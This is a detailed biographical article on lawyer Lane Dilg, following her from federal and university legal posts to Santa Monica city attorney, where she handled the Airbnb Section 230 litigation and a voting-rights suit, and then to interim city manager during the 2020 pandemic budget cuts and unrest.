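# Lane Dilg: a career from Santa Monica city government to OpenAI infrastructure policy

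## Legal training and work before city government

Lane Dilg is an American lawyer and former city official who went on to work in infrastructure policy at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She started in civil litigation and served as counsel to the US Senate Judiciary Committee around 2009 and 2010. She then spent four years as a federal prosecutor in Los Angeles before joining the legal staff of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In August 2017 she became city attorney of Santa Monica, a beach city of about 90,000 people next to Los Angeles. She ran the city as interim city manager from April 2020 to June 2021, then moved to Washington and advised the US Department of Energy before joining OpenAI.

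Only the dates from 2017 onward are firm. *Santa Monica's new city attorney takes helm* (Daily Journal, 2017), a report in a legal newspaper, gives her first day as Monday 14 August 2017. *Interim City Manager Lane Dilg to Leave Spring 2021* (City of Santa Monica, 2020) dates her start as interim city manager to April 2020, and the mayor and mayor pro tempore, Himmelrich and McCowan, said goodbye to her in June 2021 in *City Manager Lane Dilg's Leadership Saw Us Through Our Darkest Days* (2021). Most of the detail about her earlier career comes from one press release, *Santa Monica City Council Names New City Attorney, Lane Dilg* (City of Santa Monica, 2017), which lists employers and types of work but almost no years. *Senior Counsel to UCLA Named Santa Monica City Attorney* (Cervantes and Casuso, 2017), an article on a local news site, repeats much of the release and credits the city, so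 it is not really an independent source.

### Council, manager and city attorney

Santa Monica, like many American cities, has a council-manager government. Voters elect a council, which passes local laws, approves the budget and sets policy. The council hires a professional city manager to run the departments. In Santa Monica, the council rather than the manager appoints the city attorney, who heads the legal office that serves the council, the manager and the departments. The council made such an appointment again in March 2026, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Heidi von Tongeln appointed as next city attorney* (2026).

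When she took office, Dilg told the Santa Monica Daily Press that under the City Charter, which works as a local constitution, the city attorney advises the council and city officers, represents them in legal proceedings, drafts ordinances (local laws) and prosecutes criminal cases. Many city attorneys do not prosecute, because county district attorneys bring most criminal cases in California. Marsha Moutrie, who had retired in December 2016 after 22 years as city attorney, described the job to the same newspaper as "lawyering at the intersection of law, local politics and policy".

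Dilg had already done most of this work for other employers. She had argued civil suits, prosecuted crimes, advised an elected legislator and counselled a large public institution.

### Degrees in law and theology

Dilg earned a bachelor's degree from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, a master's in theological studies from Harvard Divinity School and a law degree from Yale Law School. Her published biographies do not give the years. IEEE PES's *Lane Dilg*, a speaker biography from a power industry engineering society, lists her as a Morehead Scholar at North Carolina, which the city's 2017 announcement does not mention. The scholarship, now called the Morehead-Cain, covers the full cost of an undergraduate education and is awarded for merit rather than financial need. Her Harvard degree is an academic one in the study of religion; students who want to enter the ministry usually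 take the school's longer Master of Divinity.

In May 2021, as she prepared to leave Santa Monica, Dilg told Katrina Dewey (2021) of the legal magazine Lawdragon that she had studied both law and theology in order "to enter nonprofit leadership". She believed she had drifted from that plan when she became "a real lawyer", and felt that leading a city staff of 1,800 had brought her back to it.

She was recalling this many years later, and her path sounds more deliberate in that account than in one she gave in 2017. She told the Santa Monica Daily Press that year that she could not point to a moment when she chose her career. She credited her upbringing and the values "to do justice, love mercy, and walk humbly", a phrase from the biblical Book of Micah. Both accounts can be true, since a student may want to lead some kind of service organisation without having picked a route. She does not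 explain in either what she expected theology in particular to contribute.

Dilg came closest to an explanation when she described her training in community organizing at divinity school. Community organizers bring together people who share a problem, such as tenants with the same landlord, and help them press for a change themselves, whereas a lawyer takes over the problem and argues it on the client's behalf. Organizers also aim to leave the tenants able to run their next campaign without help.

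Dilg drew the same lesson, telling Dewey that organizing is first about developing new leaders and partnerships, and only then about the project at hand. She applied this to management as well, saying that an organisation's strength "never resides in a single person", so a leader's task is to spread leadership through the staff. She also credited divinity school with her belief that a leader has to look people in the eye and acknowledge how hard their situation is. This is Dilg's own view of her leadership style and doesn't show how her staff experienced it.

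### Civil litigation

According to the City of Santa Monica, Dilg worked as a civil litigator at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) Foundation and the law firm Susman Godfrey. The city gave no dates for either job. It listed them after her government posts, so they were probably her earliest legal jobs, but this is a guess.

Civil litigators handle lawsuits between parties rather than criminal charges. They do most of their work before trial: drafting the complaint or the reply to it, demanding documents from the other side, questioning witnesses under oath, and filing motions that may end or narrow the case. The two employers used those skills very differently. The ACLU page *Women's Rights* describes the organization as working in courts, legislatures and communities to defend constitutional and legal rights. The ACLU Foundation handles much of the litigation, often against governments.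 It is unclear which of its projects employed Dilg.

Susman Godfrey says it practices high-stakes commercial litigation and represents equal numbers of plaintiffs and defendants. The firm began in Houston and also has offices in Los Angeles, New York and Seattle. It is the only commercial employer that Dilg's biographies list before OpenAI. The biographies mention no cases from either job, so they show that she had litigation experience but not how senior she was or how her cases ended.

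### Counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee

Dilg's next known post was on the Senate Judiciary Committee staff, working for Dianne Feinstein, a Democratic senator from California. The committee examines the president's nominees for federal judgeships before the full Senate votes on them. Before a hearing, the committee's staff lawyers, called counsel, read the nominee's writings, look for positions that senators will want to ask about, and prepare questions and briefings.

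According to the City of Santa Monica, Dilg advised Feinstein during the confirmation hearings of Supreme Court justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. Sotomayor's hearings were in July 2009 and Kagan's were in the summer of 2010, so Dilg must have worked for the committee for at least about a year. The two nominations called for different preparation. Staff could study Sotomayor's rulings from her 17 years as a federal judge, but Kagan had never been a judge, so they had to rely on her academic writing, her work as solicitor general and papers from her years in the Clinton White House. The Senate confirmed Sotomayor by 68 votes to 31 and Kagan by 63 to 37.

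The city also wrote that Dilg advised Feinstein "in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis" and while Congress considered the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010. This wording may describe the period more than her tasks, because other Senate committees had the main responsibility for banking and health legislation. The city's claim about the confirmation hearings is better defined. A later conference biography, ASU+GSV Summit's *Lane Dilg*, calls her a "policy counsel" to the committee, which would fit a job that involved more than nominations.

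### Federal prosecutor in Los Angeles

Dilg then spent four years as an Assistant US Attorney, a federal prosecutor, in the US Department of Justice's office for the Central District of California, which includes Los Angeles. If she went there directly from the Senate, this was from about 2010 to 2014. George Cardona, the office's second-in-command from 2002 to 2015, oversaw about 250 attorneys serving more than 19 million residents, according to the City of Santa Monica's *George Cardona Selected as City Attorney’s Office Special Counsel* (2018). Cardona later joined Dilg's office in Santa Monica.

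Such an office handles both criminal and civil cases. In the *2016 Annual Report* (2016) of the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, its head, Eileen Decker, described the work as protecting the public from criminal schemes and defending the United States against lawsuits. According to her biographies, Dilg worked on the criminal side. A federal prosecutor there typically works with investigators from agencies such as the FBI and decides what charges the evidence will support. For a serious crime, the prosecutor must normally persuade a grand jury, a panel of citizens, to issue an indictment. Most defendants then plead guilty; for the rest, the prosecutor presents the case at trial.

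Three descriptions of her caseload differ slightly, sharing only organized crime. The City of Santa Monica listed public corruption, organized crime, human trafficking, fraud and other federal offences. IEEE PES listed organized crime and human trafficking and called the cases complex, while the ASU+GSV Summit listed organized crime and child exploitation. These lists do not conflict, since child exploitation could fall under the city's "other" offences and can overlap with trafficking.

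None of them identifies a defendant, a charge or a verdict. The headlines in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *News and Press Releases* (2012) name no trial lawyers either, but they show some of the cases the office handled in a year when Dilg may well have worked there. A former mayor of Upland, a city east of Los Angeles, received two years in prison for taking a bribe from a businessman who wanted a city permit. Jurors convicted members of the Pueblo Bishops Bloods in what the office called the first racketeering prosecution in Los Angeles against a Bloods gang. (Racketeering law lets prosecutors charge members of a group for a pattern of crimes committed through it, instead of treating each crime separately.) Nothing connects Dilg to either case. Her four years as a prosecutor are well documented, but the number and results of her trials are not.

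### Senior counsel at UCLA

Dilg moved from the prosecutor's office to UCLA as senior counsel, a post she held until she left for Santa Monica in August 2017. According to the City of Santa Monica, her work there covered constitutional, employment, health, business and real estate matters. The range was this broad because UCLA runs hospitals, houses thousands of students and, as a state university, must respect constitutional limits, such as those on restricting speech, that do not bind a private college in the same way.

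Dilg stressed this scale to Dewey, describing UCLA as a billion-dollar research enterprise with 40,000 employees and its own police department. Its similarity to a city makes UCLA perhaps her most direct preparation for city government. She also worked closely with the university's athletics programme. She credited its chancellor, Gene Block, with teaching her the decisiveness she later needed as a city manager.

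The move also changed her role as a lawyer. "As a litigator, I acted primarily as an advocate," she told the Santa Monica Daily Press in 2017, meaning that she fought for a client against competing interests. Working for a large public institution, she spent more of her time as an adviser, making sure that its procedures were fair and helping it solve problems. While an advocate usually gets involved after a dispute has begun, in-house counsel can often prevent one by telling a department what the law allows before it acts.

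While at UCLA, Dilg also served on the transition team of Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, who won a US Senate seat in November 2016. The City of Santa Monica reported her membership but did not describe her role.

### The claim to have worked in every branch

*Lane Dilg*, a profile under Dilg's name on the document-publishing site Issuu, credits her with having "worked in every branch of the federal government", as well as at state and local level. Her known posts match most of this description. The Senate committee belongs to the legislative branch, and the Justice Department and the Department of Energy belong to the executive. UCLA is a state institution and Santa Monica a local one. Neither the profile nor the other biographies name a post in the judiciary.

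The wording most obviously suggests a clerkship, though it would also fit a student internship in a judge's chambers. Many graduates of Yale Law School spend a year or two working for a federal judge, researching cases and helping to draft opinions. But lawyers tend to advertise their clerkships, and the city's 2017 announcement listed none, even though it included a few weeks on a transition team.

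The announcement did mention one court-related role, Dilg's position in 2017 as an appellate lawyer representative to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states. Representatives are practising lawyers who keep their usual jobs and are not employed by the judicial branch in this role. The Ninth Circuit's published biographies of representatives include those of federal prosecutors from northern California and Washington state.

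## City attorney of Santa Monica, 2017 to 2020

### The appointment

When Marsha Moutrie retired, her longtime assistant, Joseph Lawrence, ran the office for six months while the council searched nationwide for a successor. Dilg, then at UCLA, heard about the job from a friend and mentor, a US magistrate judge. As Dilg told Dewey, the judge mentioned at a Federal Bar Association meeting that someone had approached her about the post but she did not want it. The judge thought Dilg would be perfect for it and urged her to apply.

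The council announced on 27 June 2017 that it had chosen Dilg, and she started that August at a salary of $283,872. She took charge of 24 attorneys and 18 support staff, according to the City of Santa Monica. She told the Santa Monica Daily Press that she saw the city attorney as an "ethical compass" for officials as well as their lawyer, and that she did not expect to please everyone.

She also inherited two large lawsuits from 2016. In one, two booking websites were trying to overturn the city's law on holiday rentals. In the other, residents were trying to end its system of council elections.

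### What the rental law forbade

Santa Monica had banned short-term rentals in residential districts for decades. In May 2015 the council relaxed the ban to allow what the city calls home-sharing, in which a resident with a city licence takes in paying guests for up to 30 days while also staying in the home. Letting a whole house or apartment to tourists remained illegal. Press reports often missed this history. The Los Angeles Times' *Airbnb sues Santa Monica over short-term rental ban* (2016), for example, carries a correction, added in 2024, explaining that such rentals were already illegal before 2015. The city argued that short-term rentals gave landlords an incentive to evade rent control, evict tenants and turn apartments into hotels.

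The 2015 law forbade both hosts and websites to "facilitate or advertise" unauthorised home-sharing. The word "advertise" left the law open to legal challenge, because hosts write the listings on rental sites and federal law protects sites from liability for what their users write. Airbnb and its rival HomeAway filed separate federal suits on 2 September 2016, Courthouse News reported, more than eleven months before Dilg took office. Airbnb complained that the city was punishing it for other people's listings.

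Less than three weeks later the two sides agreed to pause the case while the city considered changes to the law. During the pause a federal judge in northern California refused to block a similar ordinance in San Francisco, and in January 2017 Santa Monica amended its own. The new version gave the platforms four duties:

- collect the city's occupancy tax and pay it over;
- report listing and booking information regularly;
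- complete no booking for a property missing from the city's registry of licensed homes;
- take no fee for services connected with an unlawful rental.

A violation could bring a fine of up to $500, six months in jail, or both. The council removed the ban on advertising seven months before Dilg arrived, and this change probably did more than any other step to help the city win the case.

### Publishing a listing and processing a booking

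The companies relied mainly on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides, and it overrides conflicting state and local laws. For example, if a customer posts a false review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but generally not the review site.

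Everyone agreed that Airbnb and HomeAway were online services and that hosts supplied the listings. The dispute was over whether the amended ordinance treated the companies as publishers, who in this area of law review and edit users' material or decide whether to post it or take it down. The companies argued that it did, because they would have to monitor listings by comparing them with the city's registry. They said they would also have to remove unlicensed listings, since users would not want to browse homes they could not book.

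Judge Otis Wright, of the federal trial court in Los Angeles, refused to suspend the ordinance and then dismissed both companies' claims on 14 June 2018 (City of Santa Monica, 2018). Three judges of the Ninth Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal on 13 March 2019. Writing for the panel in *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica*, Nguyen (2019) considered what the ordinance required, rather than what a company might choose to do in response. A platform had to check the registry only when a guest tried to book, and had to refuse the transaction if the home was not on it. The platform could legally leave the listing up unchanged.

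The judges accepted the companies' prediction that they would remove unlicensed listings anyway, but held that this made no legal difference. Otherwise, Nguyen reasoned, internet companies could escape most local regulation. She used Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, to illustrate the difference between publishing and booking. Craigslist could advertise the same apartments without falling under the ordinance because it did not process the bookings.

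As a fallback, the companies argued that a local law like this one obstructed Congress's goal of an unregulated internet. The panel answered that online businesses must obey local employment, tax and zoning rules just as physical ones do.

The First Amendment claim failed for a similar reason. The companies argued that the ordinance financially burdened commercial speech, but the panel held that completing a booking is a business transaction and expresses nothing. It added that any effect on advertisements was incidental, and that the First Amendment does not protect advertisements for illegal rentals in any case.

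### The case for the companies

Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, wrote Section 230 with the Democrat Ron Wyden. In *Brief of Chris Cox, Former Member of Congress*, filed jointly with the trade association NetChoice, Cox (2018) argued that there was no real distinction between listings and bookings. He argued that a platform can tell whether a booking is legal only by checking the host's licence. Every unlicensed booking is a separate offence that could put an employee in jail, so a careful company will check each listing before it appears. Cox wrote that Congress could have made websites help enforce the law against their users but deliberately chose not to. He also cited courts in California, Illinois and Maine that had held Airbnb immune under Section 230 even though it processed the payments.

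He warned that other cities would follow with their own rules. Engine Advocacy (2019), a group that represents startups, developed this point when the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Each city keeps its registry in its own format, so a platform must either pay people to check transactions or build software that can read every format, which Airbnb might be able to afford but a new competitor might not.

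The law professor Eric Goldman raised a more specific objection in *Ninth Circuit Chunks Another Section 230 Ruling* (2019). The panel had described booking requests as "distinct, internal, and nonpublic", and therefore outside Section 230. Goldman argued that, read literally, those words would also remove protection from private messages. He added that a site could face false advertising claims if it advertised homes it would not let anyone book.

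This last objection is perhaps the companies' best. The panel treated the removal of listings as a business choice, but if Goldman is right, other laws leave a site little choice. A site could label a listing as unavailable, but it would have to check the licence first. The city had a stronger case on the fees. A platform that takes a fee from an illegal rental is profiting from its own transaction, whoever wrote the advertisement.

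Goldman also predicted that local rules would eventually end online marketplaces, which has not happened. The harm to startups is harder to judge because nobody can count the companies that never opened.

### Dilg's part in the case

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case on 16 August 2019. Dilg backed the staff lawyers handling the case and strengthened the team, but she did not write the ordinance or argue the appeal. In February 2018 she hired George Cardona from the US Attorney's Office, who argued the appeal that October against Donald Verrilli, a former US solicitor general under President Obama.

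Dilg told Dewey that the companies had hired three law firms she greatly respected. She remembered telling her own lawyers, "We're right on this one," and that they should keep their heads down and litigate. She was proud that the office had handled the case "entirely in-house". At least for the appeal, the published opinion supports her account of the lawyers on each side. It lists three firms for the companies and only Dilg, Cardona and three colleagues from the same office for the city.

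In public she talked about housing far more than about internet law. On the day of the ruling, she said in a statement from the City of Santa Monica (2019) that the ordinance stopped homes from becoming "de facto hotels" and helped residents stay in them. When the court refused a rehearing, she said the decision would help governments across the country. San Francisco, Seattle, Baltimore and the District of Columbia were among the governments that had supported Santa Monica in court, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Santa Monica Home-Sharing Law Stands After Challenge by Airbnb, Inc* (2019).

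### The Airbnb settlement

Airbnb and the city signed a settlement on 10 December 2019. Under the main terms in the City of Santa Monica's *Settlement with Airbnb Guarantees Compliance with Home-Sharing Ordinance* (2019), Airbnb would require a city licence number for every listing and limit each host to one home with no more than two listings. It would remove listings that broke this limit after 20 January 2020, send the city regular reports and pay $2 for every night booked. A city spokesperson told Casuso that the money would go towards enforcement and affordable housing (*Santa Monica, Airbnb Settle Home-Sharing Battle*, 2019).

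The limits came after the council tightened the law that September. It had learned that some hosts were running hostels in family houses. Casuso described one four-bedroom house that offered bunk beds at $49 a night and had room for 36 people.

The city had won in court by arguing that its ordinance did not require Airbnb to police listings, but Airbnb agreed to do so in the settlement. The two positions are compatible, since a company can accept by contract a duty that a city might not be able to impose by law. Dilg told the Santa Monica Daily Press that pursuing hosts was "very inefficient" while Airbnb still let them post, but that the company would now take down an illegal listing when the city gave notice. Her explanation also lends some support to what the companies had argued all along, that a ban on bookings would lead to the removal of listings.

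Airbnb had few legal options left by then. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported that Airbnb's appeal was still pending, but the city said the deadline for asking the US Supreme Court to take the case had passed. The city's account fits the usual 90-day limit, which would have run out in mid-November. Matt Middlebrook, Airbnb's head of public policy for California, said the agreement gave hosts clarity after years of uncertainty.

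It is difficult to say how much illegal renting the settlement stopped. The city predicted a dramatic reduction on the day it signed. Airbnb had about 1,400 listings in Santa Monica in February 2018, according to Nguyen, while the city counted only 351 registered home-shares on all platforms when it settled. The gap suggests that many listings were illegal, although the counts were taken almost two years apart and one home could have several listings. HomeAway did not join the agreement. Dilg said the city could now enforce the law against other platforms or negotiate similar terms with them.

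### The voting-rights suit

Santa Monica elects all seven council members at large, so every voter votes on every seat. In April 2016 the Pico Neighborhood Association and a resident, Maria Loya, sued the city under the California Voting Rights Act and the state constitution. Latino voters are about 14 percent of the electorate and live disproportionately in the Pico neighborhood. The plaintiffs argued that the rest of the city could outvote Latino voters in every race, and that a Pico district would give them a better chance of electing a candidate.

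The case went to trial in August and September 2018, and Judge Yvette Palazuelos issued a tentative ruling for the plaintiffs in November. As city attorney, Dilg was responsible for the city's defence, but her known part in the case is a public statement. In the City of Santa Monica's *Court Issues Amended Tentative Decision in CVRA Trial* (2018), she called the election system "fair and inclusive" and said that candidates preferred by Latino voters had won more than 70 percent of the time. She welcomed signs that the judge would not impose a seven-district map that the plaintiffs' expert had drawn without public hearings.

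In February 2019 the judge ordered the city to use the expert's map, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Santa Monica Election Litigation FAQ*. The city appealed, and the state Court of Appeal reversed the decision in July 2020. It reasoned that no possible district would be more than 30 percent Latino, so Latino voters would lack a majority with or without districts. It also found no evidence that the city had chosen or kept its system to discriminate. By then Dilg had moved to the city manager's office, and Cardona was interim city attorney.

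The California Supreme Court returned the case to the Court of Appeal (City of Santa Monica, 2023, *City statement on California Supreme Court opinion in CVRA case*), which later sent it back to the trial court. On 16 October 2026 a new judge, Daniel Crowley, ruled for the city. He relied on *Louisiana v. Callais*, an April 2026 US Supreme Court decision that requires strong evidence of intentional discrimination before a court can order a race-conscious change to an election system. The city argued that the plaintiffs could not meet this standard because the Court of Appeal's finding that the city had no discriminatory purpose still stood (Hall, 2026, *Santa Monica Voting Rights Case Dismissed*).

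The plaintiffs reply that *Callais* concerns the federal Voting Rights Act, whereas California's law expressly does not require proof of intent. They plan to appeal, according to *Judge Dismisses Voting Rights Suit, Plaintiffs to Appeal* (Casuso, 2026). The 2026 ruling favors the city, but it does not settle whether Dilg was right in 2018 that the system treated Latino voters fairly, because it was based on the city's intent rather than the system's effect.

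## Interim city manager during the pandemic, 2020 to 2021

### Cole's resignation and the choice of Dilg

Rick Cole, Santa Monica's city manager since 2015, resigned on 17 April 2020, five weeks after the city declared an emergency over COVID-19. Stay-at-home orders had emptied the shops, hotels and restaurants that the city relied on for taxes. In *A Final Message from Rick* (2020), Cole projected a shortfall of $300 million over the next 26 months. He wrote that staff cuts would have to start at the top and that he was stepping aside to make the restructuring easier. He also wrote that he had lost the unions' goodwill in a long fight over pensions, and that running the emergency response had made him a target for anyone unhappy with it.

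Cole was also under public pressure. More than 2,800 people had signed a petition to fire him and his deputy, Katie Lichtig, according to the local news site MyNewsLA. On Saturday the council voted unanimously to accept his resignation and put him on paid leave under a negotiated settlement. Leaving was probably not Cole's idea alone, since Councilwoman Gleam Davis said the council was acting on his recommendation "as well as our recommendation", according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *City Attorney to fill in for newly vacant City Manager position*.

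At the same meeting the council made Dilg interim city manager, starting that Monday. She had no experience running a city government, as Casuso noted in *City Attorney Lane Dilg Tapped to Run Santa Monica During Historic Crisis* (2020). But Lichtig, the assistant city manager and most obvious stand-in, was leaving too. She had announced her retirement in January and was staying on only to help with the emergency, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Assistant City Manager Katie Lichtig Will Retire at the End of May* (2020). Dilg had helped lead the city's Emergency Operations Center since 13 March, putting health orders into effect and keeping services going. Former mayor Pam O'Connor pointed out that Dilg had also never been a city attorney before the council hired her as one.

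Dilg told Dewey that she had very little time to decide. She remembered telling the council that she was not seeking the job and "probably didn't want to", but would take it because of the emergency. She thought she knew the city "backwards and forwards" from her legal work. That work had brought her into contact with every department, but she had been an adviser to the directors and now had to overrule some of them.

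### The size of the gap

The two totals usually quoted for the deficit, $226 million and $224 million, cover different periods. In mid-April, the City of Santa Monica (2020) forecast a deficit of $72 million by the end of June 2020 and another $154 million by June 2021. The $224 million forecast dates from early May and runs a year longer. LAist's *Santa Monica Is Shrinking City Government Because Of 'Devastating' Effects Of Coronavirus* broke it down as $48 million to June 2020, $102 million in the following year and $74 million in the year to June 2022. For the period both forecasts cover, the expected deficit fell from $226 million to $150 million in about three weeks.

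About two-thirds of the General Fund, which pays for most ordinary city services, came from sales, hotel and parking taxes and fees. Even in the milder forecast, finance staff expected hotel tax revenue to fall by 42 percent in the coming year.

On 5 May the council unanimously released $117 million in one-time money, mostly from reserves and cancelled or reduced capital projects. It also voted 6 to 1 for a restructuring plan from Dilg's staff that would cut ongoing costs by $86.2 million, according to the City of Santa Monica's *City Council Approves Plan for Santa Monica’s Future* (2020). Reserves alone could have covered a short slump, but staff did not expect revenue to recover fully until the 2024–25 fiscal year.

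The plan reduced the next operating budget by 23 percent. The General Fund shrank by 23.9 percent, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Santa Monica City Council Reviews Year-End Financial Health and Addresses Community Needs* (2020). Dilg later gave Dewey a figure of 20 percent, which is closer to the share of the workforce the city lost.

She credited these decisions with preserving the city's AAA bond rating, the highest grade, which helps a city borrow at lower interest rates. She also told Dewey that in spring 2020 her finance team had correctly predicted that no meaningful federal aid would arrive that year and that the economy would shut down again in December. The prediction about aid is well supported, since in October 2020 she put the city's funding from the CARES Act, the main federal relief law, at $1.14 million.

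The second is harder to reconcile with the documents from that spring. In a report quoted by LAist, city staff assumed that there would be no second shutdown in the coming fiscal year and warned that one would cost about $10 million a month. But the council set aside $20 million in case it happened, the Santa Monica Daily Press reported.

### Jobs, services and objections

Dilg described the plan to about 300 employees in an online meeting on 29 April. The city would merge departments, eliminate every assistant director position, and base layoffs on seniority, Casuso (2020) reported. Under union contracts, longtime employees could "bump down" into a lower job instead of leaving.

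The plan eliminated 337 permanent positions. Of the 126 employees who had already accepted payments to leave, 90 held one of those positions, so the city expected to lay off at most 247 people. It had also let go of nearly 150 as-needed workers. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported that by late May about 469 employees, a fifth of the workforce, had left or were about to leave.

Residents lost services as well:

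- two branch libraries stayed closed and the others cut their hours;
- street sweeping went from weekly to monthly;
- eight advisory boards stopped meeting;
- social service groups faced a 12 percent cut in grants;
- 40 school crossing guards lost their jobs.

The police department gave up only one vacant officer position, along with some civilian staff.

Ana Maria Jara cast the only council vote against the layoffs. She objected that staff had not broken down the cuts by salary, union or demographic group, as Catanzaro reported in *Santa Monica City Council Approves Sweeping Cuts, Layoffs* (2020). Lauralee Asch, a retired city employee and former labor leader, said the lowest-paid workers were losing the most jobs and that minority employees would probably suffer most. Lori Gentles, the city's head of personnel, replied that the cuts seemed to match the diversity of the workforce, which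 did not address the point about pay.

Unions and employees pressed for pay cuts or furloughs (unpaid days off) instead of layoffs. Senior executives were taking pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, and Dilg was taking 20. But she told Glaser, in *Santa Monica proposes to cut staff and amenities amid COVID-19* (2020), a report for the radio station KCRW, that the fall in revenue was "too deep for that solution". This is a good reason not to rely on pay cuts alone, but a weaker one for rejecting a mix of pay cuts and layoffs, and Mayor Kevin McKeown had said that union concessions might save some jobs. A campaign group, Save Santa Monica, claimed in *Programs Cuts and Layoffs STILL Happening* (2020) that the city's negotiators were refusing even to evaluate furloughs, though this is one side's account of private talks.

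Glaser reported that some city insiders suspected Santa Monica of using the pandemic as a cover for cuts it already wanted. Before the pandemic, the city already had about $448 million in unfunded pension obligations. Dilg denied the accusation and said the city would pay that debt down more slowly. A city using the crisis to fix its pensions would more likely have sped up the payments.

On 26 May the council restored $6.4 million. Most of it went to housing aid, including rent subsidies for up to 450 older tenants, and some went to after-school care. The council did not restore the crossing guards or a free playground programme for 1,835 children, as Casuso reported in *City Restores $6.4 Million in Budget Cuts* (2020). A petition to save the guards drew 858 signatures. It said the 40 guards were paid an average of $27,000, or about $1.1 million in total, and noted that 11 police officers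 had each received more than $400,000 in pay and benefits in 2018. Dilg told residents "There is no secret pool of money" and urged them to find other ways to provide what the city could not. She said the police were redesigning the crossing programme.

### Running the city outdoors

Dilg's interview with Dewey is the main source on day-to-day operations. The city moved as much business as it could outdoors, where the virus spreads less easily. On Ocean Avenue, it built new walkways so restaurants could put tables on the sidewalk. On Main Street, which is narrower, it turned parking lanes into parklets, small dining areas at the edge of the road. Dilg wanted to make the successful changes permanent. The city also capped the fees delivery apps could charge restaurants, though she did not say at what level.

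The beach stayed busy, and a smaller staff had to clean up after larger crowds and enforce health rules. Dilg, expressing pride more than citing measurements, called it one of the "safest and happiest places" in Los Angeles County.

In the worst weeks, the fire department brought in extra ambulances, and the city worked with its hospitals on triage, or deciding which patients to treat first. The city, which also runs a cemetery, had to bring in a mobile mortuary at one point.

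The city opened a food pantry at Virginia Avenue Park. According to Himmelrich and McCowan, a charitable fund raised $1.1 million for the pantry, grants to small businesses and a programme for Black residents. The pantry depended partly on donations, and Dilg had asked residents to support other services.

### The unrest of 31 May 2020

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests spread across the country. On 30 May, after violence in neighbouring cities, Dilg declared a local emergency and imposed an 8 p.m. curfew. The next morning, Dilg wrote in *A Message from the Interim City Manager* (2020) that Santa Monica had stayed largely peaceful, with one burglary and one broken shop window.

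By early afternoon large and mostly peaceful marches had met police lines on Ocean Avenue, while looters broke into shops downtown. Police used tear gas on the crowd. Nobody died in the unrest. The city recorded 438 arrests that Sunday and 292 reports of damage to retail businesses, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Santa Monica Begins Clean Up and Recovery*.

On 5 June, Dilg, McKeown and police chief Cynthia Renaud faced protesters outside City Hall who wanted to know why police had gassed demonstrators. Dilg promised the city would examine what had happened. People booed when she told the crowd "We are with you", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Monica mayor and police chief face anger from protesters* (2020).

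Others were angry that the police had done too little. More than 60,000 people signed a petition to remove Renaud for failing to protect businesses, KCRW reported. The council agreed to an independent review but passed a budget that fully funded the police while cutting librarians and planners. Officials said the law required a budget by 30 June and that they would reconsider police spending later, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. Renaud resigned that October. Dilg praised Renaud's reform efforts in a statement reported by LAist (2020) and acknowledged that recent events had strained relations between residents and the police.

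### What the reviewers found

The city attorney's office, which Dilg no longer ran, chose the OIR Group, specialists in police oversight. In their report, *Independent After Action and Evaluation* (2021), Gennaco, Connolly and colleagues put most of the blame on police commanders. Renaud was out of town until late Sunday morning and had approved only 20 extra officers, although one participant said the captains had hoped for as many as 100. When she arrived, she sent the captain who was supposed to direct the response out to meet protesters, so a lieutenant had to take over.

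Dilg joined Renaud and the lieutenant in the police operations centre later that day. SWAT officers on Ocean Avenue decided to use tear gas, and the lieutenant approved it by radio. Their order to disperse did not warn the crowd about gas. Dilg and other officials called the sheriff's department and the governor's office to press for the National Guard, which police had requested at about 2:30 p.m. The troops did not arrive until 8:15, because the sheriff's department had sent the first 100 elsewhere.

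The curfew was the decision most clearly her own. The city moved its start up to 4 p.m. on the Sunday, and Gennaco and colleagues concluded that police would otherwise have taken much longer to restore calm. The curfew also let officers detain suspected looters without gathering evidence of looting. Police issued 289 curfew citations that day. Santa Monica later became a defendant in a lawsuit that challenged the curfews as a way to silence criticism of the police.

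The reviewers noted that city leaders were worried enough on Saturday to impose a curfew, yet the police did not prepare seriously until Sunday morning. Dilg oversaw the police as well as the emergency response, so she bears some responsibility for the delay, though she had been in the job for only six weeks. The reviewers also considered whether budget pressure had made Renaud reluctant to pay overtime. City officials flatly denied having told her to put savings ahead of public safety, and the review did not settle the question.

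The reviewers criticised Dilg directly for giving the police a "strong A" on a podcast. They wrote that she soon recognised this was premature and ill-advised, and they thought her concern for people's physical safety was sincere. Such statements from Renaud and other city leaders had seriously damaged trust, because many residents had watched the looting live on television. In March 2021 Dilg sent the reviewers a list of the changes the city had made since, and they judged every item worthwhile. The reforms they described included a joint emergency plan for civil unrest and a civilian commission to oversee the police.

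### Imperfect information and truthful debate

"As a lawyer, you strive for perfection," Dilg told Dewey, whereas a chief executive decides on "imperfect information" and then adjusts. The budget fits this description, since she proposed hundreds of layoffs based on a forecast that had just changed by tens of millions of dollars, and the council restored some of the programmes three weeks later. Her "strong A" for the police fits the description less well, because she could have waited for the facts before grading them.

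Dilg believed in developing other leaders, a belief she traced to her training in community organizing. She acted on it in January 2021, when she made Susan Cline, the public works director, acting assistant city manager for six months. The appointment gave the city an experienced manager who would still be there when Dilg left, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Susan Cline Appointed as Acting Assistant City Manager for Santa Monica* (2021).

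When Dewey brought up the year's social upheaval, Dilg said that separating political discourse from truth "can be extremely dangerous", and that communities need responsible leaders and news organisations. She was grateful for Santa Monica's three local newspapers even when she disagreed with their coverage. Less than three weeks before the interview appeared, the OIR Group had published a report faulting city leaders for putting a positive spin on 31 May, and the city's first account of that day fell short of the standard Dilg described.

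### Departure

On 14 December 2020, Dilg told the council that she would leave in the spring because her family was moving "for public service outside of Santa Monica". The early notice gave the council time to look for a permanent city manager. She left in the week of 22 June 2021, after 14 months in the post, and moved to Washington.

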